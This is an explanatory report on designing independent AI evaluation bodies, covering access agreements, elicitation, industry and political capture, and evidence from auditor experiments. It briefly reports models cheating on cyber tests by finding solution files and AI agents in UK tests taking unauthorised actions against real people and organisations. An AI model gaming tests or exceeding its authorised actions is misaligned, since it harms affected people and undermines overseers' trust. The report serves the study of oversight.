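# How to design AI evaluation bodies that stay technically credible and independent

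## What AI evaluation bodies do, and the four ways they can fail

An AI evaluation body is a public or publicly mandated organisation that tests AI models and reports what they can do and how safe they are. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or a software agent. Training can give a model abilities that its developer did not plan, so testers usually have to try it to learn whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through growing a pathogen. Developers run such tests themselves. Governments wanted their own testers because, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most testing of the leading models happened inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results, and because some tests use secret information that only governments hold.

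The United Kingdom and the United States each set up an institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan followed in February 2024. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American body (the US centre) began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

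AI evaluation bodies depend on companies for access to the models they test and on governments for money. The design problem is to keep the bodies expert, honest and focused on testing despite this dependence.

### One test, step by step

A test begins with an access agreement, which companies have mostly entered into voluntarily. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what the institute needed: a "helpful only" version of the model, which answers requests that the public version refuses; the power to switch safeguards off; permission to fine-tune, meaning to train the model further on the tester's own examples; and regular talks with the company's engineers. The institute also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its questions. Permission to test before release is called pre-deployment access. *Expanding External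 Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic. A developer that wants a mild result can get one without disputing any findings, by granting only a few days, only the public version, or no access at all.

An evaluation body then chooses which models and risks to test. The AI Safety Institute (2024) could not test every release, so it picked models by how much computing power was used to train them and how accessible they would be. Its list of risks covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on individuals and society, agents acting on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards. For each risk, the testers try to map how an ability could lead to harm, and build tests around that pathway. Governments can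 put pressure on these choices as easily as companies can. If a minister has a subject dropped from the list, the public learns nothing about it from the evaluation, even if all the other results are accurate.

The UK testers write the experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model. This preregistration saves time and makes it harder to change what they test for after seeing the results. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are worrying, specialists probe the model by hand, which can take several weeks.

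Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out the most a model can do. Testers rewrite their prompts, break through safeguards, and build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and try again. Weak elicitation understates risk, because a patient attacker will get more out of the same model. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing budget changed both the agent's measured ability and how fast the field appeared to move. Careless tuning can also overstate a model's ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to tune on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and to report scores only from the rest, which they should not look at beforehand.

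A smaller budget or an earlier deadline is enough to distort a test at this stage, even if nobody falsifies anything, and a reader of the final score may never notice. The tester may also have a degraded copy of the model, usually because of an accidental misconfiguration, so the same guidance recommends comparing early scores with the developer's own.

To turn transcripts into scores, experts write a rubric, a second AI model grades by it, and people check a sample of the grades. Someone also has to look for cheating, such as a model finding a solution file left in the test environment; the UK institute found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers must then choose how to summarise the results. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its average score is *p*, while its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries (called pass@k) is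 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, the average is 10 per cent and pass@10 is about 65 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a tester under pressure could publish only the smaller one, even though the larger is more relevant to an attacker who can keep retrying.

The tester then reports to the developer, ideally before release, while the developer can still change the safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that findings from earlier government tests informed changes to Anthropic's defences. This is a benefit of the arrangement, but the company also sees an unwelcome finding first, and can contest it or remember it at the next negotiation over access.

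The last step is deciding what to publish. The UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming of its tests, and in 2024 it said it would publish only a selection of its results. An evaluation body has good reason to withhold some findings, such as a method for defeating a safeguard. But it could also withhold findings because they are embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how assessors should disclose their findings.

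It is therefore easiest to interfere at the start of an evaluation, by refusing access, or at the end, by not publishing the report. Tuning, running and grading leave logs, and another team could detect interference if it had them. Refusing access leaves no result to check, and withholding a report leaves none that the public can see, and neither takes any technical skill.

### Where governments house their testers

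Some evaluators, such as the UK institute, are directorates of a ministry. The minister is accountable for the body, sets its budget and can decide to redirect it.

Other evaluation bodies sit inside a standards agency, which specialises in measurement and regularly works with the firms that use its standards. A layer of management separates the testers from the minister. The US centre is part of one such agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

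A government can also designate a centre at a university, as Singapore did with the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The researchers then have whatever freedom to publish comes with an academic employer, though the state may still control the funding.

An evaluator in any of these settings may lack a regulator's power to compel a company to hand something over and to punish it for refusing. The UK government wrote in its founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. By contrast, the EU AI Office, which serves as the Union's safety institute, can exercise legal powers under the AI Act, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) point out in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*.

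It is debatable whether an evaluator is better off without such powers. In *From Safety to Innovation*, Iyer (2024) summarises a comparison of the early institutes and suggests that having little regulatory authority may have spared them the usual bureaucracy. A company also has less reason to fight a body that cannot fine it. But a body without powers needs the company's goodwill again for the next model, and Iyer reports the fear that this will erode its impartiality.

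### Four failures

Industry capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the firms it examines instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry's computers and models and feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access later. The UK institute was in that position in 2026. In the summer it disclosed that AI agents in its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, and that most of the unauthorised actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Weeks later, Ticong reports, Anthropic declined to submit the successor model for testing before release. By 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had relayed reports that OpenAI would hold back a model too. No public evidence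 shows that the disclosure caused the refusals. Still, an institute in this position has a reason to withhold criticism, which would be a sign of capture. The UK institute continued to publish criticism, releasing a critical evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

Political capture occurs when the government of the day bends a body's findings, priorities or publications to its own ends. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said the US centre was asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had already stopped publishing its test reports. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted, while others expect that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. The evidence so far is limited to the unusual reporting line and the halt in publication, and nobody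 has produced a doctored finding.

A body can also lose its expertise, because its people leave or because they can't keep up with the field. The US centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even a team that kept its staff would soon be measuring very little if it kept using last year's tests, because models improve so quickly. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 the UK institute estimated that the cyber abilities of leading models were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that pace too. Over a year, the older estimate implies growth of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 times, and the newer one 2^(12/4.7), or 5.9 times.

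Mission creep happens when a government gives a body new tasks, in addition to its original one or in place of it, until the original work suffers. Early in 2026 the UK institute ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity, which is quite different from testing for dangerous abilities. This one pilot has done no visible harm to the institute's steady run of security tests, but a dozen run by the same staff might.

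### Independence on paper and in practice

A body's formal independence consists of the protections the law gives it, such as a protected term for its director or a right to publish, while its actual independence is how freely it decides in practice. The UK institute has very little formal independence. It was created by a policy paper and lacks a statutory footing, meaning that no act of the legislature sets out its existence, duties and powers and protects them from a minister acting alone. It still calls itself an independent evaluator, and its reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra support its claim to be independent of companies. They are weaker evidence that it is independent of ministers, since nobody outside knows whether ministers held any reports back. In the American case, the reported line to the White House is informal and would not appear on an organisation chart.

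Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent when the evaluators use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure suppliers. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat tests, and to keep doing so over time. For a public body, the government counts as a supplier because it pays for the staff and often for the computers.

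### Five yardsticks

Actual independence and skill are hard to see directly. Five yardsticks make it possible to compare one institute with another.

- Depth of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from querying the model with minimal information about it, through a partial view of its internals, to full access with comprehensive information. Timing counts as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case that tests on the final version come too late for dangers that arise while a company is already using the model internally.
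- Elicitation effort. Useful signs are the computing budget, the number of attempts, the settings that the testers tried and discarded, and whether they worked with safeguards off.
- Replication by others. A second team needs the logs, the settings and the same version of the model. A joint exercise does not guarantee this. Adan and colleagues examined the three that the international network has published and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, with no documented model run of its own.
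- Publication of unwelcome findings, whether the company or the government is the one that would rather not read them. Nobody can count unpublished reports, so a sudden silence from a body that used to publish is worth noticing.
- Staff able to do the work. Headcount is a poor guide by itself; experience, turnover and the length of time a post stays empty reveal more.

An evaluation body can improve on one measure and get worse on another. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would be deeper than most outsiders have had. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) already see tensions over what those evaluators are allowed to publish.

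### What kinds of evidence there are

Direct evidence from AI institutes is limited. The oldest turned three in November 2026, the network has only about ten, and they have changed names, leaders and tasks, so no one can isolate the effect of their design.

Other kinds of evidence are also needed. Economic and political theory can explain why a tester that depends on those it tests might bias its findings, but not by how much. Field experiments and statistical studies can measure the effect, but they come from other industries. The histories of older agencies, such as India's telecom and securities regulators (TRAI and SEBI), span decades and changes of government, but each is a single case with many causes at work. Proposals for new designs can address AI's specific problems but have no track record.

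Older agencies also differ from AI evaluators in that many of them could compel and punish, which limits the comparison. The American road-safety agency can crash a car with dummies inside and publish the data, whereas an AI evaluator without legal powers cannot test an unreleased model until the developer provides it. Lessons from older agencies about pay or tenure probably apply to AI evaluators, but lessons that depend on a power of inspection may not.

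## What economic and political theory predicts about capture

Most theories of capture concern regulators, and only some of their predictions carry over to a body without a regulator's powers.

### Concentrated gains, scattered losses

In the best-known theory, industries try to acquire the state's power to tax, forbid and compel. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), listed four things an industry may seek: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitutes, and fixed prices. One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, about twice what it was worth to the industry. The cost came to roughly $25 a year for each of some 200 million people, too little for most voters to study the policy or change their vote over it. The oil companies had billions at stake, and so a strong reason to organise. A legislator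 who refused them would gain little support from voters who hadn't noticed, and the companies would work to elect someone more obliging.

Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. Across 48 states in the early 1930s, limits on the weight of trucks were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. Together these factors explained half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also analysed when states began to license various occupations, but conceded that the results were not robust. The article's most famous line is that industry acquires regulation "as a rule", and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a less absolute version, according to Conversable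 Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman still thinks that worthwhile safety rules can protect large firms from competition, because small ones struggle to pay for drug trials or banking compliance.

A body that only tests has no quotas or licences to hand out, so an industry has less to gain by capturing it. Large developers could still benefit if a government made expensive tests compulsory. But a firm may simply want a tester to exist and find little. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, arguing that it satisfied "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reprint the letter but warn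 that it records one interested lawyer's prediction and does not prove what the commission went on to do. They use the term "corrosive capture" for when firms get rules or enforcement weakened. In an evaluation body, the equivalent would be shorter tests, a narrower list of risks and milder wording.

Stigler thought preaching to commissioners was useless. He argued that the only way to get a different commission is to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. For an AI evaluation body, that would mean having an audience that notices when a report is missing, and staff whose careers do not depend on the developers.

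### The price of silence

Stigler said little about how officials favour a firm without the legislature noticing. Laffont and Tirole attributed this to hidden information in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (a 1988 working paper, published in a journal in 1991). Their model has a firm, an agency, and Congress. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and tell Congress that the search failed.

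The firm will pay for that silence, though seldom in cash. Laffont and Tirole list the usual currencies: the hope of a later job, friendly relations, restraint in criticising the agency publicly, and help for politicians who have influence over it. (Studies of officials' careers have tried to measure how much the hope of a job matters.) Such favours are clumsy and sometimes risky, so giving the agency a benefit worth 1 costs the firm 1 + λ, where λ is the loss in transfer. Congress can rely on an honest report only if

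(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

where s₁ is the agency's income when it reports the damaging proof, s₀ its income when it reports nothing, and Φ what the firm gains from silence. As an illustration, suppose silence is worth 100 to the firm and each unit of benefit costs it 4 to deliver. The most it can usefully offer is then 25, so a reward of 25 for reporting is enough. If favours passed without loss, the reward would have to match the full 100.

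The condition suggests three remedies: raise the reward for reporting, make favours harder to deliver, or shrink the firm's gain from silence. Laffont and Tirole put most weight on shrinking the gain. In their model, Congress does this by moving the firm towards a contract that reimburses its costs. The firm then has less to hide, but also less reason to be efficient.

In AI testing, the hidden proof might be a transcript of a model helping with a weapon, and Φ would be the value to the developer of releasing on time and avoiding bad publicity. Φ is smaller when the tester cannot block a release. This gives some support to the view, reported by Iyer, that early institutes benefited from having few powers. But such a tester may also have a smaller reward for reporting, or a negative one if the company responds by withdrawing access.

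Laffont and Tirole's model also predicts that only groups that want information hidden will try to influence an agency, because the agency's only discretion is over what to hide. Consumers who would gain from disclosure have no reason to try. When two groups both want the agency to stay silent, their pressures add up, even if they are opponents on everything else. In the model, a polluting firm wants to conceal its low costs and environmentalists want it to produce less, and both benefit if Congress doesn't learn what those costs are. A developer with a launch date and a minister who has just announced that developer's new data centre could similarly both prefer that a tester stay silent. Industry capture and political capture would then reinforce each other, and the tester could not rely on either group to protect it from the other.

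Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's chance of finding proof is fixed in advance, as though it depended only on the budget. This assumption fits AI testing badly, because a tester also chooses how hard to look. If the tester does little to elicit a model's capabilities, it may find nothing damaging to report, and the company benefits without anyone hiding evidence.

### A worked example with voluntary access

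In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester has found a serious defect in a company's model. If the tester keeps quiet, it has a 0.9 chance of access to the company's next model. Reporting the defect lowers that chance to 0.5. Access is worth 10 to the tester, but it loses 30 if outsiders discover that it kept quiet, which happens with probability *q*.

- Reporting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.
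- Silence is worth 0.9 × 10 − 30*q* = 9 − 30*q*.

Staying silent is the better choice when 30*q* is less than 4, which means the chance of exposure is below 4/30, or about 13 per cent. In general, the threshold is the drop in the chance of access, times the value of access, divided by the loss from exposure.

Suppose a law now requires the company to provide access whatever the last report contained. The chance of access then no longer drops, and the threshold falls to zero, so any chance of exposure makes silence the worse choice. If a weaker law let the company find excuses and cut the chance of access from 0.9 to 0.8, silence would still be the better choice when the chance of exposure was below 1/30, or about 3 per cent.

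A duty to publish every completed test by a fixed date raises *q*, the chance of exposure, because anyone can see that a report is overdue. If *q* rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the expected loss from silence rises from 1.5 to 15, compared with a loss of 4 from reporting. However, a tester could meet its duty by publishing a bland account of a half-hearted test.

Outside replication closes part of that gap, since a second team may find what the first avoided looking for. In this example, one team with a 10 per cent chance of finding and publishing the defect is not enough, because the expected cost of silence is 3, still below 4. Two independent teams with the same chance raise *q* to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, and the expected cost to 5.7. This calculation assumes the teams are independent. If each needs the same company's consent to see the model, each faces the same temptation as the first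 tester.

Real testers also care about things the example leaves out, such as warning the public. Staff who value that at more than 4 will report even if exposure is impossible. The UK institute's continued criticism of developers suggests either that its staff put a high value on reporting or that they expected to lose more by staying silent. Nobody has measured the size of the drop in access for AI testers. The nearest evidence is a field experiment in Gujarat that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

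### Influence without favours

Testers can also be captured without knowing it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes officials who sincerely come to share an industry's views for reasons that have little to do with the merits. Officials are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, who have higher status, or who belong to their social circle. Kwak cites laboratory work for each mechanism. Participants sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. Participants labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the label was in effect random.

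Kwak's main case is American bank regulation before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In one anecdote from 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's existing regulator, thinking this person was from the new bureau. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak expects this kind of influence to be strongest where regulators and industry staff resemble each other and share social networks, the industry has prestige and an attractive social purpose, and the questions are highly technical. AI testing has most of these features. Testers and developers often have the same training, and the developers have higher salaries and the newest models. The effects would appear in small judgements, such as whether a risk seems far-fetched, a tester has tried hard enough, or the developer's explanation for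 a bad result is convincing.

Shared culture need not favour the companies, though. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which many people join because they want to protect the environment. A testing body staffed largely by people who joined because they fear AI could be biased against the companies.

The theory of cultural capture is very hard to test. Kwak completely concedes this in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because regulatory decisions always have more than enough possible causes. For example, bank regulators may have favoured deregulation because respected economists did, or because presidents appointed people who already believed in it. The experiments make Kwak's mechanisms plausible, but they can't show how much of any policy those mechanisms explain.

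Kwak acknowledges that the relationships that bias an agency also help it get information and cooperation, and doubts that anyone could or should remove them. An AI tester that stopped talking to a developer's engineers would be harder to influence, but it might also spend a week testing a misconfigured model. Laffont and Tirole's remedy of making favours harder to deliver has the same problem, because a ban on contact would also block useful explanations. Kwak mostly suggests keeping the contact and countering its influence with staff from varied backgrounds, an official devil's advocate, outside scientific review, and a longer wait before former officials may lobby their old agency. Kwak is cautious even about these measures. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable, but prominent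 officials criticised the argument and policy did not change.

### Why experts stay

A body that companies cannot sway still needs competent staff to be useful. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked why an official would become an expert when government pay hardly rewards it. In their model, some officials care about policy ("zealots") and others care only about material rewards ("slackers"). Each decides whether to make the effort to learn the job thoroughly. The legislature then decides how much discretion officials get to move policy, and each official stays or leaves for better pay elsewhere.

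Slackers never invest in expertise because they place no value on discretion. Zealots invest only if they expect both to keep their jobs and to gain influence from what they learn. As a simplified example, suppose an official needs an expected benefit of more than 5 to justify becoming an expert, and the later influence is worth 8 after subtracting the private salary forgone. The official will invest only if the chance of keeping the job is above 5/8, or about 63 per cent. If either job security or influence is missing, the result is what Gailmard and Patty, borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, call a "regime of clerkship", in which officials all learn little and leave early.

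In the model, only people with strong views about policy become experts, and the legislature has to accept some of those views in the results. This is a problem for anyone who wants a neutral tester. An AI evaluation body can limit the effect of those views by letting experts decide which models to test, how to test them and what to publish, while someone else decides whether to release the models. But if its reports never have consequences, experts may have too little influence to want to stay.

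The argument applies only to knowledge that is worth more inside the job than outside it. Gailmard and Patty leave the learning of portable skills to the ordinary labour market. Much of a tester's skill is portable, since someone who can break an AI model's safeguards for a government can do it for a company at a higher salary. Knowledge of secret threat assessments, or of how a ministry uses a finding, is less portable. The harder problem for an AI institute is therefore likely to be keeping skilled people. The conventional remedy works in Gailmard and Patty's model, where a higher government wage makes experts more likely to stay.

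Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extend this line of work to wages and promotion. They find that the right personnel policy depends heavily on whether expertise has much value in the private sector, which suggests that an AI institute should be wary of copying an ordinary ministry's pay scales. In their model, politicians also cannot make an enforceable promise not to meddle.

### Why a government would tie its own hands

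The political scientist Giandomenico Majone treats that difficulty as a reason for creating independent agencies. A government that delegates work to save time or use expertise should pick people who share its aims and keep them under control. But a government may also delegate to make its promises believable. Central banks are the usual example. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and everyone knows it, so it gives the decision to people who do not have to win the election. An agency created for this purpose should have different priorities from the government's, and the government has to give up control over it.

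A minister who promises to publish whatever the testers find faces the same kind of temptation when a bad report arrives in the week of a big investment announcement. A basis in law makes the promise more believable, because breaking it then takes a public vote instead of a phone call. The commitment is still incomplete, because a legislature can repeal the law, or leave it in place and cut the body's funding. Majone's argument also applies only to governments that have something to gain from being believed.

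Carpenter describes a different route to independence. As Gailmard and Patty summarise it, a bureaucracy that builds high capacity can gain more autonomy than its political masters grant it. In Carpenter's history of American departments around 1900, officials earned reputations for doing things that nobody else could do, and won supporters in many groups. It then became politically difficult to overrule them, whatever the statute said.

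An AI institute with little formal independence could protect itself in this way, provided that people outside government can see its work, since confidential findings impress only the few who read them. Reputation also changes the result of the worked example, because a body with a good name has more to lose from exposure. If a new tester would lose only 8 from exposure, it gains by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. If a respected tester would lose 80, it gains only when the chance is below 5 per cent. A tester is therefore most vulnerable in its first years, when it is also negotiating its first access agreements.

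### Tasks that crowd out testing

Mission creep can happen without a hostile minister. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. An employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even when good measures of output exist and the worker would respond to a bonus.

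A careful safety test often gives a minister nothing to announce, whereas a study of how much AI raises productivity, or a programme to help local firms, produces a number. If the next budget depends on that number, that is enough to make staff neglect testing, even if nobody orders them to. The model supports putting testing in a separate unit with its own staff and money, so that it no longer competes with other work for hours. Rewarding the number of models tested would not solve the problem, because the staff would tend to run more tests with less elicitation in each.

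This theory conflicts with Laffont and Tirole's recommendation that the agency earn more when it reports damaging proof. Testers paid a bonus for each defect would look for defects that are easy to find and prove, and spend less time on the obscure ability that matters most. The worked example suggests a way around the conflict. Laffont and Tirole's condition depends on the difference between the rewards for reporting and for silence, so a government can widen that difference by removing the penalty for reporting. Secure access removes the penalty without paying testers for each defect.

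### When to call it capture

Capture can happen in many ways, but Carpenter and Moss complain that critics see it everywhere. Any public policy makes somebody better off, so a search for an industry that benefits nearly always succeeds, and a firm's motive doesn't prove capture. In their example, an economist saw that large firms which had already complied with American limits on cotton dust in factories no longer asked for changes, and concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia or public support would explain the rule's survival just as well.

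Their own test has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture should

- define the public interest in the case, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think American airline regulation before the 1980s comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove what the industry intended and did. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and it calls for repairing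 the regulation rather than abolishing it. An AI institute that occasionally softened a report might still be well worth having.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may lead them to miss some real cases of capture. The requirement also excludes some of what Kwak describes. If testers come to think like developers without anyone having planned it, that would not count as capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, though the evaluations could be just as lenient. Someone designing an institute has to guard against lenient evaluations whatever their cause, so intent matters much less to them than to someone accusing a company.

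The recent record of the AI institutes does not meet the test for capture by industry. Anthropic's refusal to submit a model was an action by industry, but the UK institute did not soften its criticism afterwards. The US centre stopped publishing its test reports, but no public evidence shows that a company sought the change. To establish political capture by the same standard, a critic would need to show that officials stopped the reports to keep findings from the public.

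## Experiments and statistical studies on who chooses and pays the tester

Theory predicts that testers will soften their findings when the firms they examine decide whether they get their next job. Researchers have measured this in pollution audits, car inspections, bond ratings and town accounts, and one team used a randomised experiment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules include safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who file false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on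 average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants switched to it for two years, and the others carried on as before. For the plants that switched:

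- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

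Late in the second year the team also back-checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. If plants had really been keeping their emissions just within the law, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

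The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the team measured emissions at all the plants it could reach. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

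The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over. An AI evaluation body without a regulator's powers should expect honest reports to achieve less on their own. They will change what developers do only if somebody who can act on them, such as a regulator or a large customer, takes notice.

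### Which part of the package worked?

Every plant in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee, or hand part of it back to the plant, if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

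The evidence on two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling for most of the previous year. But the timing was not random, so something else could have caused the jump. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, which suggests that fear of a check has its own effect.

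A reform in Italy came closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors used to control who audited their town's accounts. From December 2012, local offices of the interior ministry drew the names by computer. National rules still kept pay within narrow limits, and the auditors' duties did not change. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so, in a sample of 5,603 municipalities.

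After the switch, towns' net surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent. Towns did this without cutting spending, by raising over 20 per cent more property tax, mostly from property that had previously escaped it. The effects were larger where the old auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, which fits the theory that auditors please whoever controls their next job. They were also larger where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, which fits Kwak's account of influence through social ties.

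Besides changing who chose the auditor, the draw practically ended reappointment and brought almost 14,000 new auditors onto the list. In small towns, much of the improvement came where the draw picked one of these newcomers. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, whereas the Gujarat team could compare each auditor's reading with a second reading. The national government wanted the reform to produce healthier budgets, but these are only indirect evidence that auditors became more truthful.

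In a later version of the study, Vannutelli found that the effects increased with auditors' expertise, which suggests a trade-off between an outsider's lack of bias and an insider's knowledge. In December 2019, large municipalities persuaded the government to partly reverse the reform by letting them choose the heads of their audit committees again.

India has since written random assignment into national rules, though without the rest of the Gujarat package. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned to projects by a random method. The rules still list audits that a project's owner assigns, and they leave the size of the auditor's fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. A supervising agency must monitor auditors' performance, but random back-checks are not among its listed duties. If an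 auditor and a government official submit conflicting reports, the official's report prevails, which protects against corrupt auditors but also lets the government overrule honest ones.

Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the scheme also needs pooled fees and repeat audits. A legal commentary, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts depend on each other, random assignment alone may achieve much less than it did in Gujarat.

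### Garages that compete for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The fee matters much less to a garage than the repairs it hopes to sell the same customer in later years. Owners whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. On average, 7 per cent of cars failed. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, which means it led the garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that it should have failed.

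Garages with many others nearby might see cleaner cars, so the study adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. It then tested for signs of cheating. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when more garages were nearby. The rules made it easier to hide faults in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, by wiping their stored fault codes. Each competitor raised the pass rate for those cars by about 0.25 percentage points, but had close to no effect for newer cars. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

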